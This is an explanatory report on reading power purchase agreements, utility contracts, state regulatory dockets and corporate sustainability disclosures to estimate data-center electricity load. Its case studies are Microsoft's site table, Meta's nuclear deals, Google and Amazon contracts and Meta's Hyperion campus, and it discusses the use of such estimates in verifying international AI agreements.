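# Power purchase agreements and corporate energy disclosures as evidence of data-center load

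## The records firms publish about their electricity

Companies that run large data centers buy a lot of electricity, and these purchases leave records: contracts with power plants and utilities, annual sustainability reports, and greenhouse gas emissions figures. An outsider can use these records to estimate how much power a data center draws and, from that, roughly how much computing equipment it holds. Climate researchers already make such estimates. They would also interest anyone who had to check compliance with an international agreement on AI, because large AI systems need a lot of computing, which uses electricity.

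In July 2026, Microsoft published the electricity used at each place where it owns data centers. Its *2025 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025) had broken electricity down only by world region. The largest entry in the *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) is Boydton, Virginia, at 3,113,847 megawatt-hours for the year to June 30, 2025. That works out to an average draw of about 355 megawatts.

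*Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap*, a report from the sustainability news site Trellis, treats Boydton as one data center, but Microsoft defines a "location" as a metropolitan area, which can hold several. The table covers only data centers that Microsoft owns and operates, and it excludes electricity used in commissioning. Deloitte, the accounting firm Microsoft hired to review its figures, did not review the table. Where Microsoft lacked primary data, it estimated a site's electricity use from the site's capacity in megawatts, and it does not mark these estimates. An analyst who used one of them to calculate the site's capacity would only recover Microsoft's own assumption.

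### Power, energy and the ratios between them

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site uses electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy, the amount used over time. A generator that runs at 1 MW for one hour produces 1 MWh. In *How much electricity does a power plant generate?*, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) gives the example of a 100 MW plant, which at full output produces 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year. Company and national totals usually appear in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a million MWh.

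In their annual reports, firms report electricity use as energy, but engineers size grid connections and cooling in megawatts, and estimates of computing capacity also start from megawatts. Much of the work with these records is therefore converting energy to power.

A hypothetical data center, much smaller than Boydton, can illustrate the remaining terms. Its *facility capacity*, the most power its electrical equipment can deliver, is 40 MW, including power for cooling and electrical losses. That is an ordinary size for data centers run by hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that operate very large data centers for their own services and for cloud customers. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, compiled data on 403 such facilities and found a mean capacity of 39.9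 MW and a median of 36 MW.

If the invented data center uses 210,240 MWh in a year, its *average load* is 210,240 MWh divided by 8,760 hours, or 24 MW. Its *load factor*, average load divided by facility capacity, is 24 MW divided by 40 MW, or 0.6. Load factors are rarely close to 1 because operators keep spare equipment in case of failures and fill new halls with servers gradually, and because the servers are not all busy at once.

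Utilities define "load factor" differently, as average load divided by the highest load in the period (Regulation Body of Knowledge, *Load Factor*). If the hypothetical data center peaked at 30 MW, a utility would put its load factor at 0.8. The 0.6 above divides average load by facility capacity instead, because an outsider can often find a site's capacity but seldom its peak load.

Much of the uncertainty also comes from the load factor. Guidi and colleagues, who write it as *u*, had capacities for their 403 facilities but no meter readings, so they ran four scenarios with load factors from 0.48 to 0.70, using 0.58 as the central value. Their estimate of the facilities' yearly electricity use ranged from 68 to 99 TWh depending on the load factor alone. Over the same range, a 40 MW data center would have an average load of 19 to 28 MW, and one with a known average load of 24 MW would have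 a capacity of 34 to 50 MW. At the central value, an average facility in the sample would draw about 23 MW. Boydton's 355 MW is about fifteen times that, which suggests that the entry covers far more than one building.

*Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is a data center's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. If 20 of the invented data center's 24 MW reach its servers and the other 4 MW go to cooling and losses, its PUE is 1.2. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), gives Google's average across its data centers as 1.09. Microsoft's is 1.17, as reported by Oladimeji (2026) in *Microsoft Reports 25% Rise in CO₂ Emissions Amid Data Center Expansion*. Between those two values, the computing share of a 24 MW load ranges only from 20.5 to 22 MW. For an efficient modern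 operator, then, a wrong guess at PUE causes a much smaller error than a wrong guess at load factor.

A more serious mistake is to apply PUE twice. Facility capacity already includes cooling, so an analyst who multiplies it by PUE counts the cooling again. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a study of water use at 472 facilities, correctly multiplies facility power by a utilization factor to get the electricity, and only then uses PUE to calculate the computing equipment's share.

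The last ratio, a power plant's *capacity factor*, is its actual output divided by what it would produce at full power all the time. Wind and solar plants depend on the weather, while nuclear plants run at or near full output for most of the year and have the highest capacity factors of any type. A 60 MW wind farm with a capacity factor of 0.4 would produce 210,240 MWh in a year, exactly what the invented data center uses. A nuclear plant with a capacity factor of 0.9 would need to supply only about 27 MW of capacity to do the same. The data center's owner could therefore announce either a 60 MW or a 27 MW deal to cover the same load, though neither figure would equal that load.

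### Who writes the records, and for whom

Firms write each of these documents for particular readers, not to help outsiders measure a data center's load. What those readers want affects which numbers appear and whether they are likely to be too high or too low.

A *power purchase agreement* (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output, or the financial value of that output, at agreed terms. In a *virtual PPA* the parties exchange only money, and the buyer may be on a different grid from the plant. Lenders are an important audience for these contracts. According to Pillsbury, a law firm that advises on such deals, the generator usually finances construction against the contract's future revenue, so lenders examine the buyer's credit closely. A hyperscaler is about as good a buyer as a developer can find, and both sides have reason to publicize the deal. John Haw, who heads a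 British power procurement company, told the trade outlet PV Tech that contracts on Microsoft's scale send a "powerful demand signal to developers and capital markets". The same article, PV Tech's *Technical realities could ‘potentially undermine’ Microsoft’s 100% renewables boast* (2026), puts Microsoft's contracted renewable capacity at around 40 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), with 19 GW operating. Microsoft's average load across the whole company was a little over 4 GW in the year to June 2025. Firms publicizing these deals have reason to use the largest figure they can defend, which is the capacity of the power plants, many of them not yet built.

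A *utility contract* sets the terms on which a utility or grid operator connects a data center and supplies it. The utility or operator has to build substations, lines and sometimes generation, so it wants to know how much power the customer will take and how soon. Pillsbury lists minimum demand, the ramp-up period, penalties for under-use and access to meter data among the terms negotiated. The contract reflects the physical load more closely than a PPA announcement does, because a customer that overstates its needs may have to pay for power it does not use. Parts of these arrangements become public when a regulator has to rule on them. For example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected an agreement between Amazon Web Services and Talen Energy to expand a data center next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and then opened a wider proceeding on such arrangements.

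Requests for a grid connection are much less reliable than signed contracts. Tanner and colleagues cite estimates that developers hold a place in the queue by filing speculative requests for five to ten times the capacity they will eventually build.

A *sustainability report* is a company's annual account of its environmental performance. Microsoft promised in 2020 to become carbon negative by 2030, meaning that it would remove more carbon than it emits, and such a promise commits the firm to publishing something every year. Microsoft presents its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) as a record of its strategy and its progress toward its goals, and puts the data in the separate fact sheet. Local opposition also seems to have contributed to the new location table. Trellis links the disclosure to a company program to counter backlash against proposed data centers, and people who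 live near a data center want to know about that site rather than a global total. Investors are another audience, and S&P Global (2026), which sells financial research, was analyzing the table within two months.

Most of this reporting is voluntary, but the European Union's energy efficiency directive requires large data centers there to report their total energy consumption. Tanner and colleagues describe corporate disclosures as inconsistent and often incomplete. They noted in April 2026 that Microsoft's earlier reporting did not break energy down by facility. The location table has since filled part of that gap, but only for Microsoft.

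*Emissions figures* often appear inside the sustainability report, but companies calculate them by separate rules. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard that Microsoft and many others follow, sorts emissions into three scopes:

- Scope 1: the firm's own fuel use, such as diesel for backup generators.
- Scope 2: the energy it buys.
- Scope 3: the rest of its supply chain.

Firms publish these figures partly because their customers need them. Microsoft asks its suppliers for emissions data so that it can report its Scope 3 emissions, and companies that rent Microsoft's servers need Microsoft's data for the same reason.

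Scope 2 emissions are the useful part for estimating load, and they are reported in two versions. *Location-based* accounting multiplies the electricity used by the average emissions of the local grid, so the figure rises and falls with consumption. *Market-based* accounting reflects the firm's clean-energy contracts and certificates, so a change in purchasing can change the figure even when load stays the same. Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 figure rose more than tenfold in a year when its electricity use rose 24 percent, after the company stopped using short-term renewable certificates from existing projects. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) names that decision, together with data center expansion, as a main cause of a 25 percent rise in total emissions. The firm also reports that it matched all of its annual electricity use with renewable energy. Axios' *Microsoft's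 AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) notes that claim and reports that at least two data centers Microsoft is developing, in Texas and West Virginia, will rely on natural gas. Both can be true because matching compares annual totals and does not describe the power reaching any particular building.

Deloitte gave limited assurance, the lower of the two levels accountants offer, on Microsoft's emissions and company-wide electricity total. The location table, the part that could help someone interested in Boydton, had no such review.

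### Checking a declared site and finding an undeclared one

A verifier, meaning a state or international body that checks whether parties to an agreement keep it, could use electricity records to find unauthorized data centers and to check that known ones follow the rules. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) separate these two tasks in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* and list energy monitoring among the possible methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise proposes design checks against hidden rooms in AI data centers, along with inspections and satellite images to find undeclared clusters.

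Checking a declared site is easier, because the verifier has a name, a place and a number to test. Electricity records are more useful for contradicting a declaration than for confirming it. Suppose a government declares the invented data center at 40 MW. At full power all year, it could use at most 350,400 MWh. A utility record above that would show that the declaration was wrong or that the meter also served something else. A record of 210,240 MWh would be consistent with the declaration, but it wouldn't show whether the servers were training an AI model or storing photographs.

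Company publications are weak evidence for finding undeclared sites, which requires noticing electricity use that declared sites don't explain. A firm's location table contains only the sites it chose to list. S&P Global calculates that the data centers Microsoft owns account for about 43 percent of its electricity, so more than half of the total, including leased data centers, has no entry in the table. An analyst can calculate the size of that remainder by subtraction but cannot tell where the electricity is used. If an operator publishes no total, the analyst cannot calculate the remainder either. Such an operator could also keep its consumption off the public grid by putting the data center inside a power plant, an evasion technique that Wasil and colleagues list.

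For either task, the analyst collects the records, converts each one to megawatts with an error range, and combines them. The main danger in combining them is double counting, since a PPA, a utility contract and a Scope 2 figure may all describe the same 24 MW. The analyst then judges whether the resulting range is narrow enough for the question. A range of 34 to 50 MW would be narrow enough to show that a site is not on the scale of Boydton, but too wide to enforce a 40 MW limit.

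## Reading a power purchase agreement

The megawatts in a PPA announcement describe power plants. To learn about data centers from the announcement, an analyst has to establish what the buyer bought, where the plant is, when deliveries start and how much electricity the plant will produce on average. There are many deals to examine. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed 16,777 MW of the 20,448 MW of renewable power that companies contracted in 2025.

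### The terms of a deal

In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois from Constellation. Constellation gave most of the basic terms in its announcement: the buyer, the seller, the plant, the capacity (1,121 MW), the start date (June 2027) and the length (20 years). An analyst would add the grid region and any *ramp*, the schedule on which purchases build up to the full amount.

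Which product the buyer gets also matters, because a power plant can sell several. Energy is the electricity itself. Capacity, which is sold separately in some markets, is a promise to be available when demand peaks. Attributes are the right to claim that the electricity was clean. Constellation says the Clinton plant will keep sending its power to the local grid while Meta buys the plant's "clean energy attributes" toward Meta's goal of matching all its electricity use with clean energy. Such a purchase could offset consumption at any of Meta's sites.

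The next question is whether the PPA is physical or virtual. In a physical PPA, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity, which travels over the public grid, so the buyer must be in the same grid region as the plant. Pillsbury adds that where regulation rules out a direct purchase, a utility may act as intermediary in what is called a sleeved PPA. In a virtual PPA, the buyer keeps buying electricity from its local utility, and the plant sells its output into the wholesale market. The two parties then settle the difference between the market price and a fixed price. For example, if the fixed price is $50 per megawatt-hour, the buyer owes the generator $10 per megawatt-hour in an hour when the market price is $40, and the generator owes the buyer $15 when the market price is $65.

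Physical PPAs are more useful than virtual ones for locating load. A physical PPA suggests that the buyer has use for power somewhere in the plant's grid region, though the buyer might also resell it, while a virtual PPA doesn't indicate where the buyer uses power. Caileen Gamache, a lawyer who negotiates PPAs, told S&P Global that many new data centers rely on fossil fuels and that their owners may sign more virtual PPAs to compensate.

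A deal may cover a running plant, a closed plant that its owner will restart, an *uprate* (new equipment that raises an existing reactor's output) or an unbuilt plant. The buyer may have committed to take the power or may only hold a right to it. Pillsbury's *Nuclear-Powered Data Center Tracker* (2026), which lists deals by buyer, megawatts and expected year, has two entries for Google and the power company NextEra that differ in commitment. One is a 25-year contract for 615 MW from Duane Arnold, an Iowa reactor that closed in 2020 and should restart by early 2029. The other is an agreement to explore building new reactors, and an analyst should count it as zero megawatts until it becomes a contract.

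### Converting capacity to average power

A plant's average output is its capacity multiplied by its capacity factor. 1,000 MW of solar panels at 25 percent would average 250 MW, and 1,000 MW of nuclear capacity at 92 percent would average 920 MW. The nuclear estimate is more certain because American reactors consistently run above 90 percent. If the true capacity factor of the solar panels were 20 or 30 percent, their average output would be 200 or 300 MW, a fifth below or above the estimate.

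Batteries need to be counted separately because they store energy for later use but don't generate it. In October 2025 Google signed a PPA with the utility Entergy Arkansas. S&P Global describes the agreement as supporting 600 MW of solar and 350 MW of battery storage for a data center development. The total is 950 MW, but the solar would average 150 MW at a 25 percent capacity factor, and the batteries would add no generation. Google's later contract with the utility Xcel Energy covers up to 1.9 GW of wind, solar and long-duration storage in Minnesota. An analyst can't convert that total to average output without knowing how much of it is storage.

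Some newer products are even harder to convert from megawatts to energy. In its third-quarter 2026 results, Constellation (2026) reported a 20-year, 270 MW agreement under an offering called Peak+. *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) describes the offering as a way to pair the company's existing plants with batteries, new generation and demand response. Under demand response, customers cut their use when the grid is short of power, so no electricity is generated for that share of the capacity. Applying a nuclear capacity factor to the whole 270 MW could therefore overstate the energy involved.

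Microsoft's May 2024 agreement with Brookfield, an investment firm, has the largest single figure in this area, more than 10.5 GW of new renewable capacity in the United States and Europe between 2026 and 2030. At capacity factors between 25 percent, typical of solar, and 40 percent, typical of a good wind farm, that capacity would generate an average of 2.6 to 4.2 GW. The agreement is a framework, which sets a total for the parties to fill with contracts for individual plants, so an analyst who adds those contracts to the total counts the same plants twice.

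Even a correct average does not show when a data center uses power within the day or year. Pillsbury gives the example of a wind farm that produces most at night for a data center whose load peaks during the day. Companies can buy a second contract, a volume firming agreement, which adjusts the volume they pay for to roughly match what the data center uses. An analyst who could see a volume firming agreement would have something close to a load estimate, which the PPA alone does not provide.

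### Where to find the terms

The buyer's announcement is the easiest document to find and often the vaguest. The seller's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, tend to be better, because a contract that is minor for a hyperscaler can change a power company's earnings. Private sellers publish no equivalent. Vistra, a Texas power company, filed its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the day it announced its contracts with Meta. It told investors to expect a rise of roughly 13 to 17 percent in one measure of its cash flow, so it had to be more exact than Meta about how many megawatts would come from which plant, and in which years. Vistra also warned that the planned uprates were subject to "various conditions, milestones, and termination rights in certain circumstances".

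Filings do not always identify the buyer. When Vistra first reported a 20-year PPA for 1,200 MW from its Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, it described the customer only in general terms. The customer was later revealed to be Amazon, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. Guesses about an unnamed buyer can be wrong. Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* covers about 920 MW of new nuclear PPAs for which the only customer Constellation named was Walmart, which is buying 176 MW, mainly for a distribution center. The remaining 744 MW may well be for data centers, but an analyst has no basis for assigning it to a particular firm.

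Wholesale sellers in the United States that have permission from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to sell at market prices also file an Electric Quarterly Report with the agency. It lists each contract's buyer, product, dates and price, along with the quantities sold that quarter. Once deliveries begin, the report is better evidence than an announcement because it covers energy sold as well as capacity promised.

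Some technology firms have power-trading subsidiaries with the same permission, including Google Energy, which has had it since 2010. The reports cover sales but not purchases, so a subsidiary's own report shows the power it resells, such as the output of a solar farm that it buys under a physical PPA, but not how much power the parent's data centers use. To find the subsidiary's purchases, an analyst has to search the generators' reports for its name. Purely financial contracts such as virtual PPAs may not appear at all. Sales within most of Texas do not appear either, because the grid there is largely outside FERC's authority, so these reports would be little help with Comanche Peak.

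### Meta's 6.6 gigawatts

On January 9, 2026, Meta (2026) announced agreements with three companies for up to 6.6 GW of nuclear power by 2035. The sellers were Vistra and two reactor developers, TerraPower and Oklo. The total combines plants that have run for decades with reactors that may never exist:

| Part of the announcement | Capacity (MW) | Average at 92% (MW) | Deliveries | Status at signing |
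|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing output, two Vistra plants | 2,176 | 2,002 | From late 2026, in full by end of 2027 | Running |
| Uprates, three Vistra plants | 433 | 398 | 2031 to 2034 | Under contract, not built |
| First two TerraPower reactors | 690 | 635 | 2032 at the earliest | Development funding, no site |
| Up to six more TerraPower reactors | about 2,100 | about 1,930 | By 2035 | Rights to the energy |
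| Oklo campus in Ohio | up to 1,200 | up to 1,100 | 2030 at the earliest | Early development |

A third of the capacity is existing output and about 7 percent is uprates. The other three-fifths would come from two reactor designs that had no operating commercial plants when Meta signed. For those rows, the 92 percent is a guess based on older reactors.

The Vistra contracts are the firmest part, but they still need careful reading. Meta is buying all 1,268 MW of the Perry plant and all 908 MW of Davis-Besse, both in Ohio, along with uprates of 213 and 80 MW there. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, it is buying only a 140 MW uprate and none of the plant's existing 1,872 MW. The three plants' existing capacities add up to 4,048 MW, but the contracted total is 2,609 MW. According to MarketBeat, Vistra expects deliveries from Davis-Besse to begin in December 2027, so a 20-year term would run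 to 2047. That reactor's current license expires in 2037, according to Vistra (2026), so the second half of the contract depends on a renewal for which the company has not yet applied.

TerraPower (2026) gives two capacity figures for its part of the deal. Its Natrium reactor produces 345 MW continuously, and built-in heat storage can raise output to 500 MW for over five hours. Eight units would therefore provide 2.8 GW of steady power or a peak of about 4 GW. Meta's 6.6 GW total uses the lower figure, which is the right one for estimating data-center load because storage raises output at some hours by holding energy back at others. Even for the first two units, Meta had agreed only to fund early development, and the companies had not yet chosen a site.

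Oklo's 1.2 GW is even less certain. According to Nuclear News' *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026), the campus would need 16 reactors if Oklo uses the 75 MW design it is building in Idaho. The company began with a 1.5 MW design, for which the nuclear regulator denied a license in 2022, and has changed the planned size several times since. Meta is paying some of the money in advance, and according to the trade magazine POWER, Oklo will use it to secure fuel and start work on the site. The prepayment suggests that Meta is serious, but it does not make the 1.2 GW a forecast of output.

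CBS News' *Meta signs 3 deals for nuclear energy to power AI data centers* describes the three agreements as being for Prometheus, a 1 GW data center cluster that Meta is building in New Albany, Ohio. Treating the announced capacity as the cluster's load would overstate that load more than sixfold, and the two running Vistra plants alone would have more than twice the capacity Prometheus needs. The timing does not fit either, because Meta expected to open Prometheus in 2026 and most of the new reactors would arrive in the 2030s. Meta said more loosely that the projects will deliver power to the grids that support its operations, "including" Prometheus. Vistra says more plainly that the electricity will continue to go to the grid for all users.

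If every Vistra uprate finishes on schedule, the firm part of the 6.6 GW will average about 2,400 MW by the end of 2034. Only about 400 MW of that will be electricity the plants do not already generate.

### Google's and Amazon's deals with Constellation

On October 6, 2026, Google announced two purchases from Constellation on the PJM grid, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Reuters' *Google signs massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy in US* adds the two to get 3,590 MW, but they are different kinds of contract.

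The first is a 20-year PPA for 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors. Google and Constellation expect the first uprates by 2028, and TechRadar's *Google signs billion dollar deal to expand nuclear power capacity* gives the end of 2032 as the date for the full amount. At a 92 percent capacity factor, the uprates would average 819 MW of output. The uprates make up a quarter of the headline capacity and are the only part that adds to the region's supply.

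The second is a 15-year supply agreement for 2,700 MW. Reuters reports that this power has no specific generation source and that Google described the agreement as long-term revenue certainty for Constellation's operating plants. Without a specific plant, there is no capacity factor to apply. Constellation also owns a large fleet of gas plants, so even the fuel is uncertain. The average is 2,700 MW if Google is buying a constant block, but lower if the volume varies with Google's consumption and 2,700 MW is the maximum. The companies did not specify which in their announcement, but they referred to a "financial structure" under which the plants continue selling to the PJM market, which sounds more like a virtual PPA than a physical one. The two contracts together could therefore average anywhere from somewhat above 819 MW to about 3,500 MW, and the upper end would not imply that Google has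 3,500 MW of data centers in PJM.

The headline figure for Amazon's deal with Constellation a month earlier was instead smaller than the contract. Constellation (2026) titled its announcement with the 190 MW that the agreement would add at Calvert Cliffs, a nuclear plant in Maryland. Asianet Newsable's *Constellation Energy Raises 2026 Earnings Outlook After Q3 Beat* (2026) reports that the PPA is for 690 MW. It comes with a separate retail supply agreement for Amazon's operations in PJM. The difference between the two figures suggests that about 500 MW is existing output. Constellation had good reason to emphasize the new capacity. PJM's capacity prices have risen more than elevenfold since 2024, largely because of data centers, and a company that sells existing nuclear power to a hyperscaler can be accused of taking it from everyone else.

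### The gap between signing and delivery

In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor that had been closed for five years. Constellation plans to restart Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, and return about 835 MW to the grid, or 768 MW on average. Constellation first aimed for 2028, then moved the date up to 2027 after PJM approved an early connection request. In early 2026, a Constellation executive said that PJM would need until 2031 to complete some transmission upgrades, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks regulator's help for 2027 plant restart*. The company still expected to start in 2027 and was asking FERC to let it transfer grid rights from another of its plants.

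The wait between signing and first power could therefore be three years or seven. Microsoft's data centers in PJM have to run on other electricity in the meantime, and the restart will not by itself change how much they use. Adding 768 MW to an estimate of Microsoft's load would have been wrong in 2024 and would be no better justified on the day the reactor restarts.

Uprates are slow for other reasons. A reactor's owner has to order equipment, install it during planned shutdowns and get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Vistra expects to spend less than a fifth of the money for the Meta uprates by the end of 2028. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists 32 applications that owners have yet to submit, half of them due in 2027. Together they would add about 2,400 MW of electricity. The list is an independent but imperfect check on announced dates. A reactor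 whose owner has yet to apply will not deliver extra power soon, but owners can withhold a plant's name, as Constellation has done for an application due at the end of 2026.

Contracts for existing output have the shortest delay between signing and delivery because nothing has to be built. Meta signed with Vistra in January 2026 and expects its first deliveries that December. The Clinton contract shows that a short delay does not mean new load is about to appear.

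### From the contract to the data center

Clinton nearly closed in 2017 after years of financial losses. Illinois kept it open with a subsidy, funded by electricity customers, that ends in mid-2027. Meta's payments begin in June 2027 and in effect replace the subsidy. The reactor will keep supplying the same amount of power to the same grid, apart from a planned 30 MW uprate. The agreement can take effect without any data center opening, expanding or being nearby. The 1,121 MW in the PPA is the size of the plant.

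Amazon's 2024 contract with Talen Energy was much closer to a record of load. Talen sold Amazon a data center campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and agreed to supply it directly. Amazon's minimum purchases were to rise over several years in steps of 120 MW, with an option to stop at 480 MW. Outsiders could use this schedule to estimate roughly how fast Amazon meant to build, because a campus grows in steps as its owner adds buildings and fills them with servers, while a reactor's capacity does not. But the schedule set only minimum payments, and Amazon could have paid for power before it had servers to use it.

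That link weakened after FERC rejected the agreement to expand direct supply to the campus. In 2025 the two companies signed a larger contract, for up to 1,920 MW, which moved delivery to the public grid and let Amazon use the power at other sites in Pennsylvania. This contract also ramps up, reaching full volume by 2032, but the schedule now reflects Amazon's plans across the state, not just at the campus. Amazon's contract for Comanche Peak also ramps up, from late 2027 to 2032. When a plant already runs at full output, a slow ramp probably reflects either the buyer's needs or the expiry of the seller's earlier contracts, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

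PPAs are better evidence of a firm's expectations. In December 2024 Meta asked developers for proposals to build 1 to 4 GW of new nuclear capacity, with deliveries starting in the early 2030s. Thirteen months later it announced about 4.4 GW of uprates and possible new reactors, most of it in Ohio or with no site yet. It would be reasonable to conclude that Meta expects its electricity use to grow by gigawatts, that much of the growth will be in or near PJM, and that it will continue into the next decade. None of this gives the load of a building in any particular year. A firm can contract for power it will not need for years, or buy from a plant only to meet a clean-energy goal. It can also run a large data center entirely on a utility's ordinary supply, with no PPA at all. The contracted megawatts are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on its load. (Comparing a firm's whole portfolio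 with its reported consumption gives a better idea of the mismatch.)

The dates in a contract can be more informative than its megawatts. When a plant and a data center are both new, Pillsbury advises the parties to align their completion dates and agree on damages for delay. A guaranteed date backed by damages is good evidence of when the buyer expects to need power, although the parties seldom publish it.

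PPAs may also become more closely tied to local load. PJM's management has proposed that data centers on its grid either bring their own power or accept that PJM may cut them off when demand peaks. Google and Constellation call their 890 MW of uprates a response to that proposal. If PJM adopts it, a PPA for new capacity in the region would more often correspond to specific new data center load there. Contracts for existing output, such as the one at Clinton, would be no more informative than they are now.

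## Utility contracts, regulatory filings and on-site power

A data center on the public grid needs a contract with the utility that delivers its power, even if its owner has signed a PPA. The contract specifies how much power the customer may take, where, and from what date, so its megawatt figure applies to the customer's site rather than to a power plant. Utilities and their customers rarely publish these contracts, so analysts mostly work from what state regulators make public about them.

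### Reading the terms

The *delivery point* is the substation or line where the utility hands over the power. It ties the contract to a place, and its equipment sets a physical limit on the load. Utilities deliver bulk power as three-phase alternating current, so the maximum power is √3 times the rated voltage times the rated current. A line rated at 230 kilovolts (kV) and 1,000 amps can carry about 400 MW. A large site usually has several lines, with enough spare capacity to keep running if one fails, so adding up their ratings overstates the load.

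*Contracted capacity* is the most power the customer may draw at any time, so average load will be lower. It may be below facility capacity if the customer generates some of its own power, or above it if the customer has reserved room for later buildings. The ramp, which here gives the contracted capacity for each year, is good evidence of how fast the customer planned to build, because the utility has to have its equipment ready on the same schedule.

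Large customers usually pay a demand charge, for their highest draw in a period, and an energy charge, for the megawatt-hours they use. Under a *minimum-bill* clause, they pay for a set share of their capacity even if they use less. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes a proposal by the utility AEP Ohio to make data centers pay 90 percent of the costs associated with their maximum demand for ten years. Utilities want such clauses so that other customers don't have to pay for lines to a data center that never opens.

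*Collateral* serves the same purpose. The customer may post cash, provide a bank letter of credit or have its parent company guarantee the payments. The amount depends on what the utility is building and on the customer's credit, so it is a poor measure of load.

### An invented contract

Suppose the 40 MW data center invented earlier signs a utility contract, also invented. Its contracted capacity rises to 40 MW by the third year, and each month it must pay for at least 70 percent of that capacity. To get from peak load to average load, an analyst might assume that the average is between 0.7 and 0.9 of the peak:

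| Contract year | Contracted capacity (MW) | Minimum billed demand (MW) | Implied average load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 to 9 |
| 2 | 25 | 17.5 | 12 to 23 |
| 3 onward | 40 | 28 | 20 to 36 |

The lower end of each range comes from the minimum bill and the upper end from the contracted capacity. From the third year, the customer pays for at least 28 MW of demand, even if it uses less. A customer that expected to peak at 15 MW would have little reason to accept that, so 28 MW is a reasonable lower bound on the peak it expected when it signed, and about 20 MW is the corresponding lower bound on its average load. The data center's true peak of 30 MW and average of 24 MW fall within these ranges.

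Actual load can still fall below the minimum. At a demand charge of $15 per kilowatt per month, that minimum would cost $420,000 a month, or about $5 million a year. Servers for a site this size can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a firm that fears running short of power for them might pay for capacity it doesn't expect to use.

According to Martin and Peskoe, demand charges typically depend on how much power a large customer draws when demand on the whole system peaks. A data center that predicts this peak and briefly cuts its draw will have a billed demand well below its usual load.

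### What state commissions publish

In the United States, state utility commissions regulate what utilities charge. Most customers take service under a *tariff*, a standard contract with the same charges and terms for everyone in a class. A very large customer may instead negotiate a *special contract*, which often requires the commission's approval. The utility files an application with supporting testimony, and the commission opens a docket, the official case file. Consumer groups, industrial customers and others can intervene, which lets them request documents and question witnesses. In some cases an administrative law judge recommends a decision before the commissioners vote.

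Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on utilities' special contracts with data centers and found that commissions frequently approved them in short orders with only cursory analysis. Few outside parties took part, and commissions routinely granted utilities' requests for confidentiality. Martin and Peskoe are mainly concerned that the public may be subsidizing technology companies, but the confidentiality also prevents outsiders from estimating load. In Mississippi, a recent law removed the commission's authority to review contracts between utilities and data centers, so an analyst there may have no docket to search.

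When there is a docket, its public version often describes the equipment the utility wants to build, because the commission has to decide whether customers need it. Utilities tend to redact prices and load forecasts as commercially sensitive. A tariff, by contrast, discloses the minimum-bill percentage but not which customers have signed up or for how many megawatts.

Confidentiality agreements and subsidiaries also obscure who the customer is. Intervenors must sign confidentiality agreements to see sealed material, so they can't publish what they learn about a contract. The customer usually signs through a *project company*, a subsidiary created for one site, whose name may not resemble its parent's. An analyst can sometimes identify the parent through land purchases, company registrations or a guarantee from the parent.

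### Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana

On October 30, 2024, the utility Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants and new transmission lines. The title of the docket, U-37425, mentions only "a single customer" in north Louisiana. About five weeks later, Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Richland Parish. Meta calls the site Hyperion.

The customer on the electricity contract is Laidley LLC, which the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* identifies as a Meta subsidiary. The ruling concerned nonjoinder, an objection that a necessary party is missing from a case. Commission staff and intervenors submitted more than 1,400 requests for information, but Meta, which had planned the load, was not a party to the case. Neither Meta nor Laidley took part directly in the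 proceedings, according to News From The States.

The fullest public account of the arrangement is Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), a redacted filing made jointly with commission staff, Walmart and two environmental and renewable-energy groups. According to the filing, Meta would pay for six substations on its own property, supplied by eight 230 kV lines. Two 500 kV lines, each thirty miles long, would connect this local network to the wider grid. The public term sheet does not include the ratings of these lines or the campus's contracted capacity.

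An analyst can instead make a rough estimate from the power plants. Each has a capacity of 754 MW, for a total of 2,262 MW, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Utilities keep more generating capacity than their expected peak load in case plants fail. If Entergy sized the three plants to exceed Hyperion's peak by 10 to 20 percent, that peak would be about 1.9 to 2.1 GW. With the ratios from the invented contract, the average load would be 1.3 to 1.9 GW. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, makes a cruder comparison, reporting that the campus will draw twice as much power as the city does on a hot summer day.

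The campus's load may be larger or smaller than the capacity of the three plants. The settlement leaves open whether Entergy will also have to buy capacity from others to serve the campus, so the load could exceed what the plants can supply. Under the settlement, the plants are also resources for all Entergy customers. Entergy's long-term plan already included four other gas units for the early 2040s, so some of the new capacity may replace plants that Entergy would have built later.

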